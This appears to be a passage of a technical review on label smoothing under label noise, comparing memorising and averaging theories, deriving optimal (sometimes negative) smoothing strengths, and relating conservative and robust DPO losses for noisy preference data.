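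*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that some deep networks that fit noisy labels are wrong about the true class on close to a share ρ of new inputs, as the memorising theory requires. The proof covers two-class networks whose weights are all 0 or 1, and applies both to the smallest network that fits the noisy labels and to one drawn at random from all those that fit. With independent noise and suitably large training sets, the error of either on noisy test labels is close to 2ρ(1 − ρ), which is equivalent to an error of ρ on the true classes. However, networks trained by gradient descent are neither the smallest nor drawn at random.

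### When new inputs escape the noise

A model can fit noisy labels without repeating their errors on new inputs. Nikolaou proved that all models that fit their training labels exactly store the same amount of label noise, but they differ in how much of it affects these predictions. In one simulation with 4,096 examples and an average noise rate of 15%, a nearest-neighbour classifier's error was 12.5 percentage points above the best possible. The error of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, was only 0.5 points above it, although the forest fitted the training labels just as closely.

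Nikolaou built a classifier to show the extreme case. If it has seen an input before, it looks up the memorised label. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among training examples that share the one informative feature. It memorises every wrong label but almost never repeats one on a new input. Performance on the training inputs therefore does not determine the test loss or the best smoothing strength.

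Standard networks can fall on either side. *Co-teaching* (2018) reports the clean test accuracy of ordinary nine-layer networks after 200 epochs on noisy labels. If a network is right on a share b of new inputs and equally confident on all of them, the derivation holds with b in place of a, so the best p is b. The last column of the table uses this corrected rule.

| Dataset and noise rate | Accuracy the theory assumes | Measured accuracy | α* from the noise rate | α* from measured accuracy |
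|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20% | 80% | 94.1% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, 50% | 50% | 66.1% | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 80% | 76.3% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 50% | 48.9% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The noise rate gives nearly the right strength on CIFAR-10 but a much too high one on MNIST, because the networks there recovered many of the true digits. These networks used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and may have limited memorisation. That could explain why Chen and colleagues found a good match on MNIST with a different network. The corrected strengths are approximate, since smoothing can change accuracy and real networks are more confident about some inputs than others.

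The noise rate is also rarely known. Chen and colleagues point out that estimating the full matrix T for ImageNet would mean estimating a million numbers from about a million images, and they recommend using one average clean rate instead. They knew of no simple and effective way to estimate that rate, but Chen, Liao and colleagues had already proposed one. Their method measures accuracy on held-out noisy labels, sets it equal to a² + (1 − a)²/(K − 1), and solves for the clean rate a. With ten classes, an accuracy of 64% implies about 20% noise. But the method counts ordinary mistakes as noise. If a network is right on 90% of perfectly labelled images, the method gives a noise rate of about 5%.

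### The best strength for accuracy

The theory can't identify the best strength for accuracy, because a memorising network's top prediction is the training label at any α below 1, and the formula therefore predicts the same accuracy, a, at every strength. Accuracy did change in the experiments, and Chen and colleagues found that the best p for accuracy on MNIST was very different from the best p for loss. Both tended to fall as the noise rate rose, but the best p for accuracy seemed to be smaller, which means stronger smoothing. They called this surprising and left it as an open problem.

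Part of the explanation may be that memorising lowers the training loss less when smoothing is strong. With ten classes and 20% noise, a network that fits every smoothed target exactly has a lower training loss than one that predicts the average target for each image's true class. The difference is 0.94 without smoothing, 0.68 at α = 0.1 and only 0.05 at α = 0.8. When the difference is that small, a network trained for a fixed number of epochs may finish training without memorising the noisy labels, in which case it would keep more of the true pattern and make fewer mistakes. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

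When 85% or fewer of the MNIST labels were correct, test error had two minima as p varied. The lower was at a small p, where smoothing is strong, and the other was on a fairly wide plateau at p = 1, where there is no smoothing. The usual mild settings lay between them. Smoothing with p of 0.9 or 0.95 (α of 0.11 or 0.06) improved accuracy only when at least about 90% of the labels were correct. With more noise, it lowered accuracy by up to 8% compared with no smoothing.

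In the memorising theory, a little smoothing always lowers the test loss when some labels are wrong, yet here it raised the test error. Adding a little smoothing to noisy data as a precaution can therefore do harm. A search that starts at α = 0 and increases the strength in small steps could also stop too soon, because the first few steps make the error worse. Chen and colleagues speculate that overconfidence in some examples keeps the network from finding a rule that fits the mislabelled ones. They don't test this idea, and the result comes from one small network on one easy dataset.

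### Stopping before the network memorises

All of this assumes that training continues until the network has fitted the wrong labels. Chen and colleagues also measured their MNIST networks' accuracy at the early stopping point, before the fit was complete, and found that the best smoothing strengths were widely scattered, with no clear relation to the noise rate. They suggested that smoothing might be unnecessary if training stops early, and left the question for later work.

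Other experiments make the suggestion plausible. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in photographs of house numbers, with some of the labels flipped. When they stopped training at the best moment, test error approached zero as the training set grew, even at sizable noise rates. When they trained to a perfect fit, test error rose roughly in line with the noise rate. A network that has not yet memorised the wrong labels makes far fewer confident mistakes, so smoothing has fewer to soften.

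But early stopping depends on the network learning the true pattern first. In the arithmetic tasks of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), both small and large networks fitted the noisy labels before the clean ones, so stopping early would keep the memorised mistakes and lose much of the pattern. Choosing when to stop also requires a validation set, whose labels may be noisy too.

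### What the theory predicts for clean labels

If every label is correct, ρ is zero and the best smoothing strength is also zero, as it was for a photograph with only one possible label. Yet practitioners routinely smooth labels that are mostly correct, and often report better results. Chen and colleagues leave open whether smoothing can help without label noise, and what theory would explain it if it can.

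Their prediction comes from scoring the network on its training inputs, where a network that has memorised clean labels never makes a mistake. It does make mistakes on new inputs, and confident mistakes incur a high loss whatever their cause. Under the corrected rule, a ten-class network that is right on 95% of new images should assign probability 0.95 to its chosen class, which corresponds to α = 0.056 even though no training label is wrong.

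## The best strength when a model averages noisy labels

A model that averages the labels of many similar inputs learns how often each label occurs, and noise has already spread those labels across several classes. Suppose 1,000 nearly identical photographs all show cats, and annotators mislabel 20% of them, choosing evenly among the other nine classes. If the model has to give all 1,000 the same prediction, it minimizes its training loss by putting 0.8 on "cat" and about 0.022 on each other class. Smoothing correct labels with α of about 0.22 would give the same prediction.

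In general, noise at rate ρ changes the average target exactly as smoothing with strength Kρ/(K − 1) would. That is also the best strength for a memorising network, because it corrects the network's overconfidence. In a model that averages the labels, the noise has already lowered confidence by that amount, and smoothing lowers it again. With α = 0.1, the best prediction for "cat" falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

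### When the best strength turns negative

Let r* be the smoothing strength that works best when every label is correct. With noisy labels, the noise and the smoothing together should add up to r*. Each of them keeps only a fraction of the one-hot target, and the fractions multiply:

(1 − α)(1 − Kρ/(K − 1)) = 1 − r*

Solving for α gives the result that Wei and colleagues published in 2022:

α_opt = [(K − 1)r* − Kρ] / [(K − 1) − Kρ]

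With two classes, α_opt is (r* − 2ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). The formula comes from writing the average loss on noisy labels as the loss on clean labels plus a term that depends on the model's confidence, then choosing α to cancel that term. The two losses are then equal for every model, so they have the same minimum.

The best strength is zero when ρ = r*/2 and negative when there is more noise than that. The table gives values for two classes.

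| Noise rate (ρ) | r* = 0 | r* = 0.1 | r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.67 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −4.00 | −3.50 | −2.00 |

At α = −0.67, the target is 1.33 on the labelled class and −0.33 on the other. If 20% of labels are wrong, the average target for the true class is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, the same as if every label were correct and unsmoothed.

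The theorem assumes that a best strength for clean labels, r*, exists. It converts r* into the best strength for noisy labels but gives no way to find r*. If r* is unknown, Wei and colleagues suggest treating it as zero, which makes the best strength negative whenever there is any noise.

The result also concerns the loss averaged over all the noisy labels annotators might have given. A real training set contains only one draw of those labels, and a network that fits that draw exactly gets no benefit from the averaging. If annotators mislabel cats more often than dogs, no single α cancels the noise for both classes, and the model becomes overconfident about dogs.

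### How well the formula predicts experiments

On Waveform, a small two-class dataset where r* is about 0, the loss behaved roughly as the formula predicts. With clean labels and no smoothing, it was 0.180. At noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the formula's strengths gave losses of 0.198, 0.217 and 0.191, compared with 0.406, 0.540 and 0.631 without smoothing. Overcorrecting with α = −0.67 at 10% noise raised the average target for the true class above 1, so the loss had no minimum and reached −28.

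The clearest accuracy results come from AG News, a set of news articles in four classes. Accuracy on clean labels was highest without smoothing, at 88.20%, so r* is 0.

| Noise rate | α from the formula | Accuracy at α = 0.2 | Accuracy at α = 0 | Accuracy at the formula's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | 86.99% | 87.79% | 88.00% |
| 20% | −0.36 | 85.67% | 86.80% | 87.75% |
| 30% | −0.67 | 83.47% | 85.24% | 87.21% |
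| 40% | −1.14 | 81.04% | 82.39% | 86.43% |

The smoothing strength given by the formula was the best of those tried at three of the four noise rates, and only 0.05 points below the best at the fourth. This is stronger support than the theory leads one to expect, because in a model flexible enough to learn the class frequencies, any α below 1 keeps the true class ranked first. The formula alone therefore gives no reason for accuracy to change.

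The formula does less well when r*, the best strength for clean labels, is hard to measure. On Splice, another small two-class dataset, r* was 0.8, but it beat no smoothing by only 0.4 points. With that value, the formula gives 0.75 at 10% noise, while the best measured strengths were −0.4 and −0.6.

Wei and colleagues also swept the strength on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34. The table shows test accuracy for some of the values they tried.

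| Smoothing strength (α) | No noise | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92.91% | 88.88% | 81.48% | 73.16% |
| 0.4 | 93.05% | 87.13% | 81.50% | 74.21% |
| 0 | 91.44% | 85.08% | 80.42% | 75.34% |
| −0.4 | 93.55% | 87.55% | 81.58% | 75.95% |
| −2 | 93.30% | 88.78% | 83.64% | 76.11% |
| −6 | 93.14% | 88.94% | 84.52% | 77.42% |

At 20% noise, strong smoothing, whether positive or negative, beats none by almost four points, and the difference between the two is well within the variation between runs. At 60% noise, only negative smoothing helps. The direction of the change agrees with the theory, but the size does not. With r* = 0, the formula gives strengths of −0.29, −0.80 and −2 at the three noise rates, but the best result at each rate (leaving aside the tie at 20%) came from −6, the most negative strength in the sweep.

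The training procedure may explain part of this. Negative smoothing applied from the start makes a network extremely confident before it has learned much. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels moved to the next class, a network trained with α = −0.4 throughout reached 19.71% accuracy, while one trained with ordinary cross-entropy for 120 epochs before switching to α = −0.4 reached 89.60%. The sweep includes only the better of the two results at each strength. After the switch, the learning rate was only one millionth, and a more negative α makes every gradient larger, so some of the advantage of α = −6 could come from larger steps in this last stage.

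The pattern also depends on the kind of noise. When 20% of CIFAR-10 labels were changed to the next class, accuracy was 90.49% with the best positive strength and 89.70% with the best negative one. On labels with real human mistakes, negative smoothing did better, but often only slightly. With the worst of the human labels for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77.69% for ordinary training, 82.76% for the best positive strength and 82.99% for the best negative one. On the human labels for CIFAR-100, the corresponding accuracies were 55.50%, 55.84% and 58.59%.

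### Smoothing does the opposite of loss correction, yet helps

Researchers had been using negative smoothing under another name. Loss correction adjusts the training loss for a known or estimated noise rate. One version, backward correction, multiplies the losses for all the possible labels by the inverse of the noise matrix T, so that the wrong labels cancel on average. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, put it side by side with label smoothing. Apart from a constant factor, and with a = Kρ/(K − 1), the two are

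smoothed loss = loss on the label + α/((1 − α)K) × sum of the losses on all classes

corrected loss = loss on the label − (a/K) × sum of the losses on all classes

Backward correction for symmetric noise is exactly negative smoothing with strength −a/(1 − a), which equals α_opt when r* = 0. Wei and colleagues also treat forward correction, which applies T to the predictions, as negative smoothing. This is true only of its minimum in a fully flexible model, since the two losses have different shapes elsewhere.

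If backward correction removes the effect of noise, smoothing should make it worse. Lukasik and colleagues found that it usually made things better. They replaced 20% of the training labels with labels drawn at random and measured accuracy on clean test labels, running each CIFAR experiment five times. These are their results with α = 0.1, where both corrections also assume a = 0.1:

| Dataset and network | No change | Smoothing | Backward correction | Forward correction |
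|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.44% | 83.95% | 77.23% | 80.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 77.98% | 80.98% | 77.32% | 79.66% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.06% | 60.70% | 53.91% | 61.29% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.93% | 59.04% | 52.25% | 60.00% |

Raising α far above the noise rate improved all three methods further on the CIFAR datasets. Backward correction had been less accurate than no correction but became more accurate, and forward correction at high α generally gave the best accuracy. The noise rate was a poor guide to the best α, even for methods that should, in theory, set α to that rate.

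On ImageNet, smoothing raised accuracy only slightly, from 70.86% to 71.55% at α = 0.2, but it fell to 70.59% at α = 0.6. Accuracy peaked at the α expected from the noise rate, though forward correction reached 73.35%, a gain almost four times as large.

The networks' predictions on the training set suggest that memorisation does not explain why smoothing helped. Without smoothing, the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 reproduced only 18% of the wrong labels and predicted the true class for 40% of the mislabelled images. At α = 0.2, it reproduced 8% of the wrong labels and predicted the true class for 53% of those images. Even without smoothing, the network fit few of the wrong labels, which puts it closer to the averaging regime, and positive smoothing still raised its accuracy.

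Lukasik and colleagues attributed the benefit of smoothing to weight shrinkage. In a linear model trained with squared error on centred data, smoothing multiplies every weight by 1 − α. For linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy, they proved that the smoothing penalty is smallest when all the weights are zero, so it shrinks the weights much as an ordinary weight penalty does. They illustrated this with two clusters of points in a plane, switching 5% of the labels in one cluster to the other cluster's label. The noise pulled the boundary towards the affected cluster, and either smoothing or a weight penalty moved it back.

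The squared-error result can't explain any gain in accuracy, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. The cross-entropy result is a more promising explanation, because that penalty can also rotate the decision boundary, as Beck and colleagues later showed for correctly labelled data. But a toy problem with two clusters is weak evidence about deep networks, and Lukasik and colleagues left open how to combine the shrinkage explanation with the theory of loss correction.

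They also tested distillation with noisy labels. Müller and colleagues had found that smoothing a teacher network makes it a worse teacher when the labels are clean, but here it raised the student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.98% to 64.48% with ResNet-32 and from 64.31% to 65.63% with ResNet-56. The reported gains on CIFAR-10 were much larger, six to nine points, but the comparison is hard to trust because the baseline is identical to the accuracy of the networks without distillation.

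The extra accuracy did not come with better-calibrated probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 0.111 without smoothing, 0.108 at α = 0.1 and 0.156 at α = 0.2. Backward correction at the same two settings gave 0.214 and 0.266.

### From one label per input to many

As label noise increases, the best smoothing strength rises under the memorising theory but falls, eventually below zero, under the averaging theory. The algebra is correct in both, and a short calculation shows that they are the two extreme cases of one formula.

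Take two classes and an input with n noisy labels, each wrong with probability ρ. As in the case of the blurry photograph, training on smoothed targets gives the true class the probability

f = (1 − α)θ̂ + α/2

where θ̂ is the share of the n labels that name the true class. Its average is 1 − ρ and its variance is ρ(1 − ρ)/n. The photograph example measured error against the annotators' own frequencies. Here the right answer is the true label, so f should be 1.

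Write m = ½ − ρ for the average lead of the true class over an even split. The expected squared error is then

E(1 − f)² = ¼ − (1 − α)m + (1 − α)²[m² + ρ(1 − ρ)/n]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − α* = (m/2) / [m² + ρ(1 − ρ)/n]

With n = 1, the bracket equals ¼ for every noise rate, so α* = 2ρ, the two-class result for a model that memorises its labels. As n goes to infinity, the variance disappears and α* approaches −2ρ/(1 − 2ρ), which is Wei and colleagues' formula with r* = 0. The table covers intermediate values of n when 20% of labels are wrong.

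| Labels per input (n) | Best strength (α*) | Error at α = 0 | Error at α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| 10 | −0.42 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| 100 | −0.64 | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| Infinite | −0.67 | 0.040 | 0 |

Noise scatters the observed frequencies, which makes positive smoothing useful, and pulls them towards ½, which makes negative smoothing useful. More labels reduce the scatter but not the pull. The photograph example had only scatter, because disagreement among annotators was part of the truth there, so its best strength could never be negative.

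The sign changes at

n = 2(1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ)

When noise is rare, a model must average just over two labels per input before negative smoothing helps. The threshold rises to 2.7 labels at 20% noise and six at 40%. With four labels per input, the best strength is −0.15 at 20% noise but +0.29 at 40%. High noise therefore favours negative smoothing only if the model averages enough labels to overcome the extra scatter.

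Most datasets have one label per image, so n stands for the number of similar examples whose labels a network effectively combines. Chen and colleagues trained without weight decay until their networks fit the training data almost perfectly, which keeps n near 1, and their losses followed the memorising formula. A small model trained on a lot of text, as on AG News, could have a much larger n.

The calculation uses squared error. With log loss, the best strength doesn't change sign for any finite n, because there is always a probability of ρⁿ that all the labels are wrong, and at α = 0 the model would then give the true class a probability of zero, making the loss infinite. At 20% noise, the best strength for log loss is 0.12 with two labels, the same as for squared error, but 0.03 with three instead of −0.05. Negative strengths would also require probabilities above 1 for inputs whose labels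 all agree, which a softmax can't produce. For test loss, the formula's negative strengths are therefore reachable only when the model shares its predictions across so many inputs that the labels it averages are never all wrong.

### The same change in high dimensions

El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied a linear classifier, which does share its weights across inputs. The classifier is trained with squared error and a ridge penalty on two Gaussian clusters. They let the number of training examples and input dimensions grow together in a fixed ratio, and derived the exact accuracy and squared error on new inputs.

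Backward correction works as intended when examples far outnumber dimensions. When the two are comparable in number, it still gives the right output on average, but it magnifies the labels and therefore the scatter caused by the noise. In the formulas, the number of examples per dimension acts much like n in the calculation for separate inputs.

This can be made exact for symmetric noise. With labels coded as +1 and −1, smoothing multiplies every label by 1 − α. Taking their formulas with no ridge penalty, 20% noise and cluster centres two units either side of the midpoint, the α that minimises squared error is:

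| Examples per dimension | Best strength (α*) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.09 |
| 10 | −0.31 |
| Unlimited | −0.67 |

The limit is again −2ρ/(1 − 2ρ), and the sign changes at about five examples per dimension. Each input here has only one label, so the averaging comes entirely from the shared weights.

Multiplying all the labels by the same number doesn't affect accuracy, because it multiplies all the weights by that number and changes no predictions. El Firdoussi and Seddik tested their theory on Amazon product reviews with 1,600 examples and 400 dimensions. When both classes had 40% of their labels flipped, accuracy on book reviews was 66.84% without correction and 66.68% with it. Treating the two labels differently, to allow for one class being more than twice as common as the other, raised accuracy to 75.69%, compared with 78.78% for clean labels.

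These results don't explain the large accuracy gains from strong smoothing on CIFAR-10, because in the linear model with symmetric noise, smoothing can only change confidence, not accuracy.

### Extreme smoothing

Lu, Xu and He (2023), in *Rethinking Label Refurbishment*, found the same two-sided pattern on CIFAR-10 as Wei and colleagues, and also found it on MNIST. Under symmetric noise, the best positive strength was 0.8 or 0.9, far above the usual 0.1, and most negative strengths also beat ordinary training.

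They attribute the benefit of extreme smoothing to how little the weights move. At α = 0.9 and ten classes, the labelled class has a target of 0.19 and each other class 0.09, so the targets are nearly uniform and the labels have only a weak influence on training. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, a weight penalty quickly reduced the overall size of the weights, while extreme smoothing hardly changed it. Under extreme smoothing, the weights moved only a small distance from their starting values, similar to the distance under an explicit penalty on that movement. This corrects the shrinkage explanation, at least for large α, because smoothing keeps the weights near their starting values rather than near zero.

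Staying close to its initial weights plausibly protects a network from wrong labels, because memorising individual labels requires large changes to the weights. With such strong smoothing, fitting the wrong labels also barely lowers the training loss, so a network trained for a fixed time may never fit them.

The accompanying theorem does not explain why smoothing would help. It treats a very wide network as a kernel method, a kind of linear model with fixed features. It shows that full training with smoothing multiplies the ordinary solution by 1 − α and adds the same term to every class, so the predicted classes do not change. The bound on test error contains a factor of 1/(1 − α), which is 10 at α = 0.9, so the bound gets worse as smoothing gets stronger. Any advantage must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as stopping training early.

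Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021), in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*, offer a different account. When smoothing is very strong, all the logits stay close to zero, and the smoothed loss is then approximately

ln K + ½ × variance of the logits − (1 − α)(z_y − z̄)

Only the last term depends on the label. Its sum over all K possible labels is zero whatever the model predicts, so it is a symmetric loss, meaning one whose sum over labels is constant. Symmetric noise only multiplies the average of this term by 1 − Kρ/(K − 1). The best logits shrink by that factor but keep their order, so training on noisy labels leads to the same predicted classes as training on clean ones.

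This argument applies even to models too simple to learn the true class frequencies, for which ordinary cross-entropy offers no such guarantee. The argument also averages over all possible noisy labels, so it does not involve memorisation. Shoham and colleagues prove a full version for linear classifiers and a weaker, local version for networks. They only sketch how to extend the proofs to the label-smoothing penalty.

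For negative smoothing, Lu and colleagues argue that very confident predictions also make a loss nearly symmetric. Their proof requires the sum of the losses over all classes to be nearly the same for two similar predictions. Cross-entropy violates this requirement when predictions are close to certain, because changing a class's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million adds 6.9 to the loss for that class. The benefit of large negative strengths on CIFAR-10 still lacks a convincing explanation.

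### Learning from human preferences

The choice between adding and subtracting a loss has come up again in training language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked one answer as better. In *Lecture 6* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert dates the method to May 2023 and credits it with making this kind of training much more accessible.

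DPO is a two-class classifier in disguise. For each answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under the model at the start. The logit gap g is this number for the preferred answer minus the same number for the other, times a constant β. The loss is

L(g) = −ln σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

This is ordinary cross-entropy with a one-hot target, so the loss keeps widening the gap, in the wrong direction if the person chose the wrong answer.

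Suppose each preference is flipped with probability ρ. Two corrections are in use:

conservative DPO: (1 − ρ)L(g) + ρL(−g)

robust DPO: [(1 − ρ)L(g) − ρL(−g)] / (1 − 2ρ)

Conservative DPO is label smoothing with α = 2ρ. Robust DPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), is backward correction, which is negative smoothing with α = −2ρ/(1 − 2ρ). At 20% noise, their strengths are 0.40 and −0.67, the first and last entries in the table of labels per input.

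The two losses have very different effects on a single pair. The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap at ρ = 0.2; a negative number means the loss narrows it.

| Gap (g) | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 |

Conservative DPO stops widening the gap at 1.39, where the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.8. Robust DPO never stops on a single pair, because its gradient stays above ρ/(1 − 2ρ), or 0.33. Other pairs with the opposite preference have to counteract it, so robust DPO depends on the model pooling many comparisons.

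Chowdhury and colleagues derive the conservative loss as an upper bound on the exact loss for the observed preferences. If flips occur at rate ρ, that exact loss is −ln[(1 − ρ)σ(g) + ρσ(−g)], which is forward correction. They object that, unlike their own loss, neither of these equals the clean DPO loss on average. They also prove that when a policy's log-probabilities are linear in d parameters and it is trained on N pairs, its reward falls short of the best policy's by an amount of order √(d/N)/(1 − 2ρ). The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ) is 1.67 at 20% noise and goes to infinity as ρ approaches ½.

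The proof for robust DPO assumes a known flip rate, although in practice the rate is tuned by cross-validation. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, robust DPO did better than both plain DPO and conservative DPO when noise was added to the preferences. That fits the averaging account, but the theory covers a linear policy with plenty of data. A large model that goes over the same pairs many times could memorise them.

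Later work still uses both signs. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) repeats the derivation of the conservative loss. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), which studies noise that depends on the content of the answers, and *DARC* (2026), a method for handling disagreement between annotators, use both the conservative and robust losses as baselines. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the formula for robust DPO with a plus sign, which makes it the conservative loss, and then compares it with label smoothing. Because the name "robust DPO" can refer to either loss, it helps to check the sign before comparing published results.

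*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. As noise rises across that range, the smoothing strength α goes from 0.10 to 0.40 in conservative DPO and from −0.11 to −0.67 in robust DPO, so the choice between positive and negative α matters more than the exact noise rate.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) tested robust DPO on preferences flipped at random to protect the annotators' privacy, and it beat plain DPO. It also beat plain DPO when privacy was not required and the researchers flipped about 27% of the preferences anyway. The paper likens this to label smoothing, but the comparison is loose because robust DPO cancels the flips on average, leaving the expected loss unchanged. If the gain is real, it must come from the randomness of the flips. The paper proposes testing the gain on a larger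 dataset.

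## What smoothing costs and buys when labels are clean

When every training label is correct, the memorising theory gives a best smoothing strength of zero, and the averaging theory takes the best strength, r*, as given. Smoothing can still lower the test loss because models make confident mistakes on new inputs, but this doesn't explain why accuracy sometimes rises too.

The accuracy gains on clean labels are small and uneven. Across five networks trained on CIFAR-100 in *Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025), smoothing changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.4 percentage points. In one CIFAR-10 experiment in *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing*, smoothing with α = 0.11 cut the test loss from 0.84 to 0.52, but the test error rose from 12.3% to 12.5%.

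### Two changes in one

Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, offer an explanation that needs no wrong labels. With unlimited data and a flexible model, training on smoothed targets gives class k the output f_k = (1 − α)θ_k + α/K, where θ_k is the true probability. Most accounts treat f_k as the estimate of θ_k, which makes it biased. Yamasaki and Tanaka undo the smoothing first:

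estimate of θ_k = (f_k − α/K)/(1 − α)

This estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. Seen this way, label smoothing changes both the loss function and the rule that turns logits into probabilities. The new rule can give estimates below 0 or above 1. With ten classes and α = 0.1, they range from −0.011 to 1.1.

To separate the two changes, they designed a modified loss that smooths the model's output as well as the target. If q is the smoothed target, then

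modified loss = −Σ_k q_k ln[(1 − α)f_k + α/K]

With the modified loss, f_k estimates θ_k directly. On a single example, the loss is lowest at an infinite logit gap, so it doesn't limit the gap as ordinary smoothing does. At α = 0 it is ordinary cross-entropy, and as α approaches 1, minimising it becomes equivalent to minimising the squared error between the output and the one-hot target. On average, the modified loss equals the loss from adding random label noise at the smoothing rate and then applying forward correction for the same noise.

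The gradient shows how the modified loss behaves. With two classes, if f is the probability of the label, the gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

(1 − α)² · f(1 − f)/[s(1 − s)], where s = (1 − α)f + α/2

This factor is near zero whenever the model is almost certain, whether it is right or wrong. The table, calculated from the formulas, shows how strongly each loss raises the labelled logit at α = 0.2.

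| Probability of the label | Ordinary cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.001 |

An example whose label the model gives almost no probability has almost no influence on training under the modified loss, but under ordinary label smoothing it has about 90% of the influence it would have without smoothing.

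### The cost in efficiency

Ignoring surprising examples wastes information if they occur as often as the model predicts. Statisticians measure this waste by asymptotic relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of the best available method divided by that of the method used, in very large samples. A method with an efficiency of 0.5 needs twice as much data as the best one to estimate the coefficients equally well.

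Yamasaki and Tanaka calculated the efficiency of the modified loss for logistic regression with one normally distributed input and labels that followed a logistic model exactly. In that case, minimizing ordinary cross-entropy is maximum likelihood estimation, which no other method can beat in large samples.

| True coefficients (intercept, slope) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
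| (0, 1) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| (0, 2) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| (0, 4) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| (2, 4) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

With coefficients (0, 4), the modified loss needs 28% more data than ordinary cross-entropy at α = 0.2 and 52% more at α = 0.8. With coefficients (0, 1), it needs at most 6% more. A steeper slope puts more inputs at probabilities near 0 or 1, where the modified loss gives examples little weight. In simulations with 25 to 800 training examples, the errors in the coefficients and the test error also grew with α.

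Here the bias disappears in large samples and smoothing raises the variance, so the best strength is zero as long as the model is correct. In the variance-based optimum for a single photograph, by contrast, smoothing lowers variance but adds some bias.

### Resistance to outliers

The same loss does better when the model is wrong. In a second simulation, Yamasaki and Tanaka drew 95% of the data from the logistic model and made the other 5% copies of a single point, which they moved from −10 to 10 and gave each label in turn. In many of the cases where the true model made this point very unlikely, a larger α brought the coefficients closer to the truth and lowered the test error, especially when the slope was steep. The test error improved by more than it had worsened in the first simulation.

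The modified loss resembles older methods for robust logistic regression in that it limits the loss from any one example, which ordinary cross-entropy does not. The most an example can add to the lowest possible loss is (1 − α) ln(K/α + 1 − K), or 4.06 with ten classes and α = 0.1.

The smoothing strength therefore controls a second trade-off between efficiency when the model is right and robustness when it is wrong. Yamasaki and Tanaka give no formula for the best α. The usual theoretical measure of robustness, the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate infinite, is uninformative for two-class problems. Their evidence for robustness is this simulation, which they ran once per setting.

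Both simulations also leave out ordinary label smoothing, because its coefficients don't converge to the true values, which would make the comparison unfair. The gradient table suggests it would resist outliers much less well. The title's claim about label smoothing is actually about the modified loss.

### Does squeezing the logits help?

Yamasaki and Tanaka then compared the two versions on CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 twenty times for each setting. If squeezing the logits is what makes smoothing useful, ordinary smoothing should win. These are the average test errors:

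| Smoothing strength (α) | Label smoothing | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.84% | 7.84% |
| 0.2 | 7.81% | 6.97% |
| 0.4 | 7.68% | 6.70% |
| 0.6 | 8.30% | 6.89% |
| 0.8 | 9.52% | 7.36% |
| Approaching 1 | not tested | 7.62% |

The modified loss had lower error than ordinary smoothing at every strength. Ordinary smoothing improved on the unsmoothed network by at most 0.16 points, about as much as chance would produce with twenty runs. The modified loss improved on the unsmoothed network by 1.14 points at α = 0.4, where its error was clearly lowest. Yamasaki and Tanaka interpret this minimum as the balance point between efficiency and robustness, since even a large network can't represent the true probabilities exactly.

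They attribute ordinary smoothing's poor results to its probability estimates. After the smoothing was undone at α = 0.2, the estimates for 81% of the test images included at least one value outside the range from 0 to 1. But these values missed the range by very little on average, and undoing the smoothing never changes which class ranks first, so it is unclear how out-of-range values would cause mistakes.

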